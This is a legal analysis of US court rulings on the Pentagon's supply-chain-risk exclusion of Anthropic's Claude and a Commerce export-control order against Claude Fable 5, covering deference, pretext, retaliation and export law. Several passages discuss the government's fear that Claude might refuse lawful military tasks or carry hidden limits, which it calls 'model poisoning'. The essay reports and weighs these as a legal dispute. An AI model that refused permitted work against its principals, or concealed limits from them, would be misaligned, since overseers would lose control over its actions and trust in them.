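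Officials may also hold evidence that they cannot disclose. In *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to review a decision about overseas air routes that the President had approved. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that it would be "intolerable" for judges to overturn executive action without seeing the secret information behind it. Congress has since reduced this problem in supply chain cases through FASCSA, which lets the government show classified material to the judges alone. Claims of secrecy also warrant some caution. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance. The families argued that it had never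 contained real secrets, but a federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005.

Secrecy seems to have mattered little in Anthropic's case. Michael's memorandum was based mainly on negotiations in which Anthropic had taken part, so the company already knew most of the department's complaints about it.

The remaining reason is speed. If a supplier has weeks to answer before an official can act, a dangerous product may stay in use during a war. FASCSA reflects this concern by making an exception to advance notice in urgent cases.

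### The Supreme Court cases behind the argument

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is the case usually cited for leaving predictions to officials. Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because he had a criminal record, had failed to disclose earlier firearms convictions and had a history of alcohol problems. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that granting a clearance involves predicting how a person will behave, that outsiders without expertise cannot sensibly judge such a prediction, and that nobody has a right to a clearance.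 He wrote that the President's authority over classified information comes from the Constitution, which gives the President command of the armed forces.

Blackmun also wrote that courts hold back from military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In *Egan*, no statute clearly gave the Board power to review clearances. FASCSA, by contrast, gives the D.C. Circuit power to review exclusion decisions and requires it to set aside any that are arbitrary, violate the statute or lack substantial support in the record. *Egan* therefore supports giving weight to the Secretary's prediction about Claude, but it is much weaker support for declining to review the findings Congress required him to make.

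In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a presidential proclamation that restricted entry to the United States by nationals of several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The immigration statute let the President suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he found that it "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause" and doubted that the President had to explain his finding in detail. The challengers also pointed to Trump's campaign call for a ban on Muslims entering the country, but the Court held that the proclamation could reasonably be understood to rest on a justification unrelated to religious hostility.

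In a dispute about AI, a government lawyer can cite the case as support for accepting a security judgment without demanding proof. The case also suggests that an official's hostile public remarks do not automatically defeat an order with a plausible security rationale. But the immigration statute required only one very general finding, whereas FASCSA requires specific findings about necessity and alternatives. The proclamation also followed a worldwide review by several agencies, while Michael wrote his four-page memorandum after the President and Hegseth had announced the result.

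*Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) concerned government buying in peacetime. A 1936 law required companies with larger federal contracts to pay at least the minimum wage prevailing in their locality. Steel companies complained that Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had drawn the localities for their industry far too broadly. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to sue, because Congress had written the law to instruct the government's purchasing agents, not to protect sellers. The Court said that the government, like a private business, can choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it will buy.

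The government has since lost much of the immunity it won in that case. In 1952 Congress gave companies a way to challenge these wage decisions, and in 1970 the D.C. Circuit began allowing disappointed bidders to sue over contract awards. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. The government is still free to choose its suppliers, but a company can now ask a court whether officials followed the law in choosing them.

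### How the majority read "manipulate"

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, had to decide whether a supplier that openly restricts its own product can be a "supply chain risk" under FASCSA. The definition has two lists of verbs, one for what a supplier might do to a product and one for the effect on how the product works. Both end with "otherwise manipulate". The first also includes "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "extract data". Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole definition to suppliers with bad motives.

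Katsas disagreed. He found that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic's petition for rehearing, quoted by The Vanguard USA, says he took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's reasons for restricting Claude did not matter. On that reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks.

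The text gives this reading some support. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs, and a person can extract data without wishing anyone harm. The comparison with Section 3252 also supports it, because that statute uses "adversary" and "subvert," which Katsas found pointed more clearly to hostility. He accepted that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part. At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She dissented, but her observation could not change the result under the majority's reading.

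But suppliers arrange, operate or control their products all the time. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its program, as the National Law Review points out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

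A defender of the ruling can reply that meeting the definition is only the first condition, because the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure will do. This reply works if courts examine those findings carefully, but if they defer heavily there too, a broad definition leaves very little to stop a Secretary from excluding almost any supplier.

### The evidence about Claude

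The majority then asked whether the department had enough evidence that Claude presented such a risk. According to MeriTalk, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The argument depends on Anthropic being both willing and able, because a company that lacked either the will or the ability to restrict its model against the government's wishes would pose little risk.

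As evidence of Anthropic's ability, Katsas relied largely on the company's own descriptions of its work. It had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It had also trained the model on a "constitution", a document of principles to guide its behaviour. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said this training taught Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse surveillance work even if the contract allowed it. A buyer would also struggle to rule out such a refusal in advance, because broad principles do not provide a list of forbidden tasks to check.

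As evidence of Anthropic's willingness, the majority cited the refused contract term, Claude's earlier refusals of government requests, and the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. These facts are less persuasive than the evidence of ability, because Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the majority also gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy, and objects that a policy disagreement is not itself a security risk.

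The training evidence also doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, which train their models to refuse some requests too. Anthropic differed from them in refusing to sign the "all lawful uses" clause. The majority treated this as evidence of how the company might behave later, which is a fair inference up to a point. But that reasoning means a supplier can become a security risk partly by negotiating in good faith for terms the department dislikes, which was Henderson's main objection.

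The government also changed its account of the danger during the case. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By the hearing, the government's lawyers had dropped the claim that the company could interfere with Claude after deployment. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build in limits before deployment that the department's tests would miss. Anthropic told the court that this "retreat" alone made the designation unlawful, Law&Crime reported.

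Under the *Chenery* rule, that objection could have decided the case, because lawyers cannot defend a decision on grounds that the official did not give. But Michael's memorandum also called Claude a "black box", so the later theory has some basis in the original reasons. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found the training enough even if Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, considering the same evidence, called the administrative record "slim".

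### Alternatives, urgency and notice

Anthropic argued that the department could have ended the contract without labeling the company a threat to national security. The majority doubted that the label had done much damage, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It added that an ordinary termination for the same stated security reasons would have carried the same stigma, according to the National Law Review.

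The valuation is weak evidence, since investors may have been responding to the company's commercial sales while defence contractors were dropping its products. The stigma argument is better, though it assumes the department would have announced those reasons when it ended the contract. A stronger defence of the designation is that ending the contract would have removed only the Claude models Anthropic supplied directly and left in place those that contractors had built into the department's systems.

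The department could also have reviewed each system and removed Claude only where a refusal would be dangerous. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay, expense and uncertainty of such a review. Deference mattered here because the review was plainly possible, and the court let Hegseth decide that it was not reasonable. An office that used Claude to summarise long documents did not pose the same risk as a weapons system, but he did not have to treat them differently.

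On urgency, the majority pointed out that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It therefore held that the department could constitutionally notify Anthropic and hear its objections after the exclusion took effect. Anthropic replied that the department had contradicted the claim of urgency by keeping Claude in military use for up to six months. This objection is serious but not conclusive, because a commander may reasonably keep a tool running during a war to avoid the danger of removing it suddenly, and still want to stop anyone from relying on it further.

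The department also failed to follow FASCSA's notice procedure, but the majority treated this as harmless error, meaning a mistake that did not change the outcome. Anthropic eventually responded, and the department reconsidered without changing its findings. According to the petition for rehearing, the majority said that earlier notice "would not have affected" the Secretary's decision. That may well be true, but it is an awkward reason to excuse the mistake. Notice exists partly so that an official hears the other side before committing to a position, and Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on February 27.

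### The free speech claim

To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech and that the government had taken a seriously harmful action against it because of that speech. The majority agreed on the speech and the harm but found "no causal connection" between them. It noted that the department had not retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy and had continued to seek a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations.

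The sequence of events supports this explanation. Hegseth had tied the designation to the contract clause before he imposed it, and he acted when the deadline passed. But an official can have two motives, and Trump and Hegseth both attacked Anthropic's politics or rhetoric when they announced the measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found retaliation on largely the same facts, so the two courts disagreed about the officials' motives as well as the law.

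According to the D.C. Circuit case summary, Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. The full court may disagree. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, and expects the court will probably rehear this one.

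### The government's own purchases

The argument for deference is strongest when officials decide what the government will buy for itself. Suppose a general must choose an AI model to help run an air defence system. She cannot find every situation in which the model might refuse an order by examining its training, and her tests can cover only some of them. She has good reason to prefer a supplier she trusts, even if the one she rejects has been honest. Under *Perkins* the government can make that choice, and even Judge Lin accepted this.

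Deference is harder to justify when a purchasing decision restricts other companies. The FASCSA order bars contractors from using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract", and that phrase has no clear boundary. The National Law Review raises two uncertain cases: an accounting tool that only indirectly supports the work, and a program with Claude inside it that a contractor's whole staff uses. Some contractors may therefore remove Claude entirely. The department would then have affected many purchases other than its own, without having to justify any of them.

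Even so, the majority's ruling did not revive Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and military contractors, because FASCSA does not apply to the rest of a contractor's business.

### Orders that bind the public

Lutnick's June order against Claude Fable 5 restricted what Anthropic could provide to private users. It did not concern government purchases, so *Perkins* and the government's freedom to choose its suppliers could not justify it. *Egan* is also a poor fit, because a person who pays for a commercial AI model is not asking the government to trust them with its secrets.

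The other reasons for deference still have some force. Commerce officials may know things about foreign intelligence services that a judge does not, and a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities could do damage within days. *Trump v. Hawaii* helps the government more here than in the procurement case, because the order applied to foreign nationals and the Court gives the President wide latitude over foreign affairs. But the order also covered foreign nationals living and working in the United States, and in practice it cut off Americans too. Those users had made no agreement with the government and received no warning.

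Export control law gives the government an advantage that does not depend on any theory of executive power, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A company may therefore find it harder to challenge an ECRA order that affects millions of users than a contractor does to challenge the loss of one contract.

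A prediction of danger does not give the President a power that Congress has not granted. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and his officials argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown* without finding that they were wrong about the danger. Similarly, a President who ordered every American hospital to stop using a model because of a predicted sabotage risk would need a law authorizing the order, even if his prediction deserved great respect.

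## The argument that criteria and truthful reasons bind security decisions

Truman lost the steel case because no statute supported him, while Hegseth had two statutes but, his critics argue, ignored the conditions in both. Congress let the Secretary exclude supply chain risks, but it defined the risk and required certain findings first. The critics say these limits would have no effect if he could apply the label to any supplier he distrusts. Judge Lin accepted this argument in August 2026, and Judge Henderson made a similar one in her September dissent.

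In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It objected that Hegseth had bypassed established procurement rules, under which the department could have ended the contract, ordered work to stop or begun debarment proceedings. Instead he used a rarely invoked law that, according to the brief, Congress wrote to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors. Just Security made the same objection to the use of Section 3252, which it described as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems.

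Fifteen outside briefs supported the company in the D.C. Circuit, with signatories including the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. TechNet and other technology groups signed a brief as Industry Trade Associations (2026). Trade associations also told the California court that their members had lost contracts and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. They feared officials could treat any of them the same way without findings or process. These accounts are useful evidence of how contractors reacted, though they are little help in determining what Congress meant.

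### Whether Anthropic was an adversary

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract restrictions gave it an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition of supply chain risk in Section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the definition, which centers on "an adversary," as aimed at covert acts rather than a position a company states openly in negotiations. The Senate report behind the law supports her reading, because it described suppliers slipping counterfeit or malicious code into military systems.

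The government answered that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no support for that inference. The evidence consisted of public criticism and one executive's question about a military operation, after months of polite negotiation. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, many defence technology vendors could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, so Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that were enough, the Secretary could designate any supplier he considered arrogant or difficult. Lin said she would reach the same conclusion "even according maximum deference".

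A military buyer has good reason to care about trust, and a supplier's behavior under pressure is one of the few signs of it available. Lin answered that the department can act on distrust through its normal purchasing powers. The government replied that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum, and that existing rules stop contractors from giving a debarred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might include much of what contractors buy from Anthropic, so the government's point had some force, though its lawyers raised it too late.

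### The findings the Secretary had to make

Hegseth's written finding on less intrusive measures repeated the words of the statute, and Lin called it boilerplate. She found no discussion of any particular alternative in the record or the letters to Congress, and Michael later declared only that the department had considered some. She inferred that Hegseth had announced the conclusion without reasoning his way to it. He might have weighed alternatives in conversation, but Congress required a written discussion so that others could check.

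Lin suggested that Section 3252 requires no advance warning because Congress expected the targets to be foreign intelligence services and terrorists, and relied instead on checks inside the government. This explains why it mattered so much to her who wrote the risk assessment. The regulation gave the task to the intelligence under secretary, not to Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the department had not amended the regulation, and he did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. An official outside the negotiation might have noticed that Anthropic could not reach Claude once the department had installed it.

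The government argued that these errors were harmless, partly because nobody could doubt Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. She applied a strict test, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. By the government's reasoning, an official who decided early enough could skip every later step and call the omissions harmless.

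### When the stated reason is not the real one

Judges usually accept an agency's explanation without investigating its officials' motives. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the leading exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it, and that the Justice Department did so only after Commerce officials sought a request.

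The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported asking the question. It still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his explanation did not match what the record showed about how he had reached it. A decision can therefore fail for pretext even if an honest official could lawfully have made the same one. The administration ran short of time and printed the census forms without the question.

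The ruling leaves a new agency head free to arrive with a policy in mind and ask staff to find legal support for it. A court also may not reject a stated reason merely because officials had other, unstated reasons. To win, a challenger has to show that the stated reason was contrived.

Lin found signs of this in the order of events, since Hegseth announced the designation before Michael wrote the memorandum justifying it. Every document supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the later litigation, except a vendor's report of February 26, which she found contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Agencies had worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply chain concerns.

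The government defended the sequence by citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Department of Homeland Security had tried to end a programme that sent some migrants back to Mexico while American courts considered their cases. After a judge set aside its first attempt, the department reconsidered and reached the same result. The challengers called the reconsideration a sham because the Secretary already knew what result he wanted. The Supreme Court ruled for the department, holding that his prior preference did not make the decision unlawful.

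The government argued that Hegseth had likewise only expressed a preference before the formal process began. Lin distinguished the cases mainly by how long the officials took. The immigration officials spent six weeks on a question they had already considered once, while Michael produced his factual case in one business day. Speed alone is weak evidence, because Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and knew the dispute well. It counts for more because Hegseth had publicly called the decision final before Michael finished writing.

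Lin also relied on the government's change of explanation. In a court declaration of March 17, Michael still warned of interference during an operation, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from updated versions. By the summer, government lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning a hidden change to a future version of Claude. The change of explanation does not prove bad faith, since an honest official might drop a claim after learning that it was wrong, but it removed the most alarming part of the original justification.

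Michael's email of March 4, telling Amodei that they were "very close", strengthened the case for pretext. It was outside the official record, which judges may look beyond when they see evidence of bad faith, and Lin said she did not need it to reach her conclusion. The email is hard to reconcile with the government's account of the risk. If Anthropic could have removed the danger by signing the "all lawful uses" clause, the danger was only a disagreement about contract terms. But if Anthropic could poison a future model whatever it signed, the department had little reason to keep negotiating. The department might reply that a company that had given up its restrictions would be less likely to impose them secretly, but that would be surprisingly lenient toward a company it suspected of sabotage.

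### Free speech, due process and the other agencies

Under the retaliation test that Lin applied, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove it would have done the same anyway. The government argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and that officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

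She gave weight to the fact that Hegseth acted the day after Amodei published his refusal, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems because Hegseth had already set the deadline. Michael's memorandum is better evidence because it complains about Anthropic's hostility in the press, which makes the company's public statements part of the official reason.

Governments have more freedom to act on a contractor's speech than on a private citizen's. Lin held that the more lenient test for contractors did not apply, because the measures went well beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even under that test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

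On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it owed the company a warning and a chance to respond before it acted. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the department had put on a public list of Chinese military companies without adequate notice. Lin found no urgency in Anthropic's case, partly because the department decides when to install any new version of Claude. She also thought notice would have helped the department, since Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistake about access to installed models.

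Section 558 of the APA forbids agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. Lin found that the Department of War and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had violated it by cutting off Anthropic. The government had described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping".

The government won some claims. The Section 558 claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, failed because Lin did not consider the steps they had taken final. Four bodies that had taken no part in the measures won on every claim. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had cited the relevant procurement statutes only in passing. Her ruling faults the President's directive as retaliation and a denial of due process, but it does not hold that a President lacks the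 power to direct what agencies buy.

### Judge Henderson's reading of FASCSA

Unlike Lin, Henderson had to interpret FASCSA, the basis of the designation that survived. She concluded that Congress had passed it against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk. She did not think it was meant for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

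At the May hearing, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, agreed with her but also argued that even if FASCSA covered reckless conduct that created a risk of sabotage, Hegseth had not alleged any such conduct. A court could therefore rule for Anthropic without holding that every designation requires malice.

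Henderson's reading fits a common rule of interpretation. When a list ends with "otherwise" and a general verb, American courts often limit the verb to conduct like the items before it. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this rule to "otherwise obstructs" in a criminal statute, limiting it to interference with evidence used in official proceedings. Read the same way, "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA would cover something like sabotage or the secret extraction of data, but not the ordinary design of a product.

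Her main difficulty is that Congress already had the wording of Section 3252 when it passed FASCSA in 2018, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". The change must have had some purpose. It could mean that officials need not prove a link to a hostile power before excluding a criminal or a corrupt insider. That reading would cover more people without turning a published restriction into sabotage.

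When Congress gives officials power, the Constitution requires it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The law firm BCLP says the brief it drafted for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, argued that the government's actions lacked one. The objection is weak as a direct attack on FASCSA, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. But courts sometimes read a statute more narrowly to avoid such doubts.

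The technology industry continued to object after the ruling. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticised the decision for widening the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

### The petition for rehearing

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the four arguments in Anthropic's October petition.

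- The majority's reading of FASCSA gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required, relying on a single sentence about urgency, and the majority wrongly excused this as harmless.
- The Constitution requires notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to act without it.
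- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own attacks on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology".

The due process argument relies on D.C. Circuit precedent. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the court held that the State Department should normally notify an organisation with a presence in the United States before labelling it a foreign terrorist group. Anthropic says it received less protection than such groups do. The D.C. Circuit had also ruled for Hesai on similar grounds five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. The majority's best answer is that the war with Iran created an urgent need absent from those cases. Whether the ruling conflicts with precedent therefore depends on whether a court should accept the Secretary's brief statement of urgency or require him to explain why the department could not have given even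 a few days' notice.

The government opposed the petition in November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. It had already told the three judges that any procedural errors were harmless and that Hegseth had exercised "considered national-security judgment", according to Law & Crime.

The ruling could affect many negotiations even if no Secretary signs another designation, because a supplier that knows about the power may give way as soon as an official mentions it. This matters although officials rarely use FASCSA this way, as Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes. The first two arguments in the petition seem the most likely to interest the full court, since they concern the meaning of a statute that applies across the government, while the retaliation argument depends more on the facts of one case.

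### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes, since FASCSA lacks Section 3252's reference to an adversary. The regulation on the intelligence under secretary and the duty to explain alternatives to Congress are also specific to Section 3252. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority could therefore both be right on these points.

The differences between the statutes explain much less of the dispute over alternatives, because both statutes require the same finding. Lin wanted evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives, while the majority accepted his preference for a "clean break". The letters to Congress gave Lin another reason to doubt him, but the courts differed mostly in how much explanation they expected from a Secretary making a security judgment.

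The D.C. Circuit judges had been cautious in April, when they refused to suspend the designation. According to the D.C. Circuit case summary, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. They had not yet considered the merits, and a company seeking such a suspension must meet a demanding test, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. Katsas and Rao nonetheless took a similar approach in September.

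The difference in wording did not affect the constitutional rulings. Lin and the majority applied the same First Amendment to the same company and largely the same events, and reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted. But Lin was also reviewing the President's directive and the ban on all commercial activity with military contractors. Those measures are much harder to explain as security precautions than the narrower FASCSA exclusion, so they made retaliation look more likely.

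Lin would probably have ruled for Anthropic even if both statutes had used the FASCSA definition, since her findings on retaliation, pretext and alternatives did not depend on the word "adversary". Katsas might well have ruled against the government if both had used the Section 3252 definition, since he saw a clearer requirement of hostility in that older wording and accepted the California court's finding on motive as reasonable. The wording of FASCSA may therefore have decided the case in Washington, while the outcome in California depended on how closely Lin was willing to examine the Secretary's reasons.

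## The argument that a model ban needs its own statute

Lin and Henderson objected to how Hegseth used two supply chain laws. The objection to the June order against Claude Fable 5 is instead that Lutnick used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals, in a way that took a product off the American market. Critics of the order want any ban on a model in public use to rest on a statute written for that purpose, which would define the danger and set a procedure.

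Some of these critics think the June order was unlawful. Others think it may have been lawful but that export control law is a bad basis for such orders. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, takes the second view. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" but argued that Congress must supply standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

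Anthropic's chief executive had asked for something similar in an essay on AI policy days before the letter arrived. Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block a model if a third-party assessment found that it presented unacceptable risks. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, he wanted to limit that power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The four House members who questioned Lutnick on June 18 raised a related concern in their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published. They asked what guidance other developers could use to tell whether their models might face the same restrictions.

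### The provisions behind the June letter

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, which let outside lawyers check its legal basis. He relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a part of ECRA that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on military intelligence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it lets the Commerce Department require a licence by private notice if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user.

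Neither provision fits the order well. Section 4817 authorizes controls on technologies that have come through the identification process the House members asked about, and Fable 5 had not. The department's best answer is that the provision's example of an interim control is telling a person that they need a licence. Congress evidently expected some controls to come before a full regulation. But if officials can impose interim controls on a technology that has not been identified, the identification process becomes optional.

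The military-intelligence regulation covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign person. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A government lawyer could answer that a control limited to the listed countries would achieve little, because a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a company in Germany. That is a sensible point about a product sold online, but it would also justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online product that an intelligence service might want.

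### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls. Users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could run a copy. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the model abroad and "release of the model" to a foreign person, which can happen inside the United States under the deemed-export rule. The order's legality therefore depends largely on whether answering a question sends or releases anything that the regulations control.

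Existing interpretations mostly favour Anthropic's customers. In a 2016 rule, Commerce's export control bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not "reveal" the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that calling a conversation with Fable 5 a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". If such a conversation is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals using the model in the United States.

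The department's most promising reply involves distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities this way. If repeated access can reproduce much of what the weights contain, the department might argue that access amounts to a release.

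Export law already deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. By analogy, the possibility of distilling a model should not turn every use of it into a release. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distillation may be easier than reverse engineering. The risk of distillation is still a reason to restrict accounts that send enormous numbers of questions, but it does little to justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer who asks five questions a day.

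The department would face another difficulty if it won this argument. The regulations exempt technology and software that a company has made widely available to the public. Anthropic never published the weights of Fable 5, so the exemption would not normally cover them. But if the department controls access to the model, the exemption might apply, because Anthropic had offered that access to the general public for three days. The exemption would not cover access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

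Rozenshtein considers the model weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the actual technology. A control limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who were not permanent residents. It would have been easier to defend in court but possibly worse for security, because it could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

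Members of Congress have also acted as though export law does not normally cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill had still not become law in late November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). It is useful evidence of how legislators understood the gap but weak evidence of what ECRA means, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. The bill would give Commerce this authority only if the department found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

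### Whether future answers can be controlled

The government could avoid the dispute about access by arguing that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include certain tools for cyberattacks. If a user in another country got instructions from Fable 5 for building such a tool, those instructions might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released them to that user.

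This theory supports a licence requirement for particular answers. It is much harder to extend to the whole model, because most answers, such as spreadsheet help for an engineer in Brazil, have nothing to do with controlled items. The letter also named the two models without mentioning their outputs or any controlled item they would help someone build. The answers did not exist when Lutnick signed the letter, so the department would again be controlling potential access.

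Rozenshtein sees one way to justify a ban on all foreign access, as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The argument also requires a broad reading of "export". Officials would be restricting millions of lawful exchanges because they could not tell in advance which few would be unlawful. Legislatures sometimes grant powers that broad, but they usually do so explicitly.

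### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department once had a published test for controlling models. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, is best known for limiting how many advanced chips companies could send to most countries, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The new category covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except models whose weights were already public and closed models less powerful than the best public ones.

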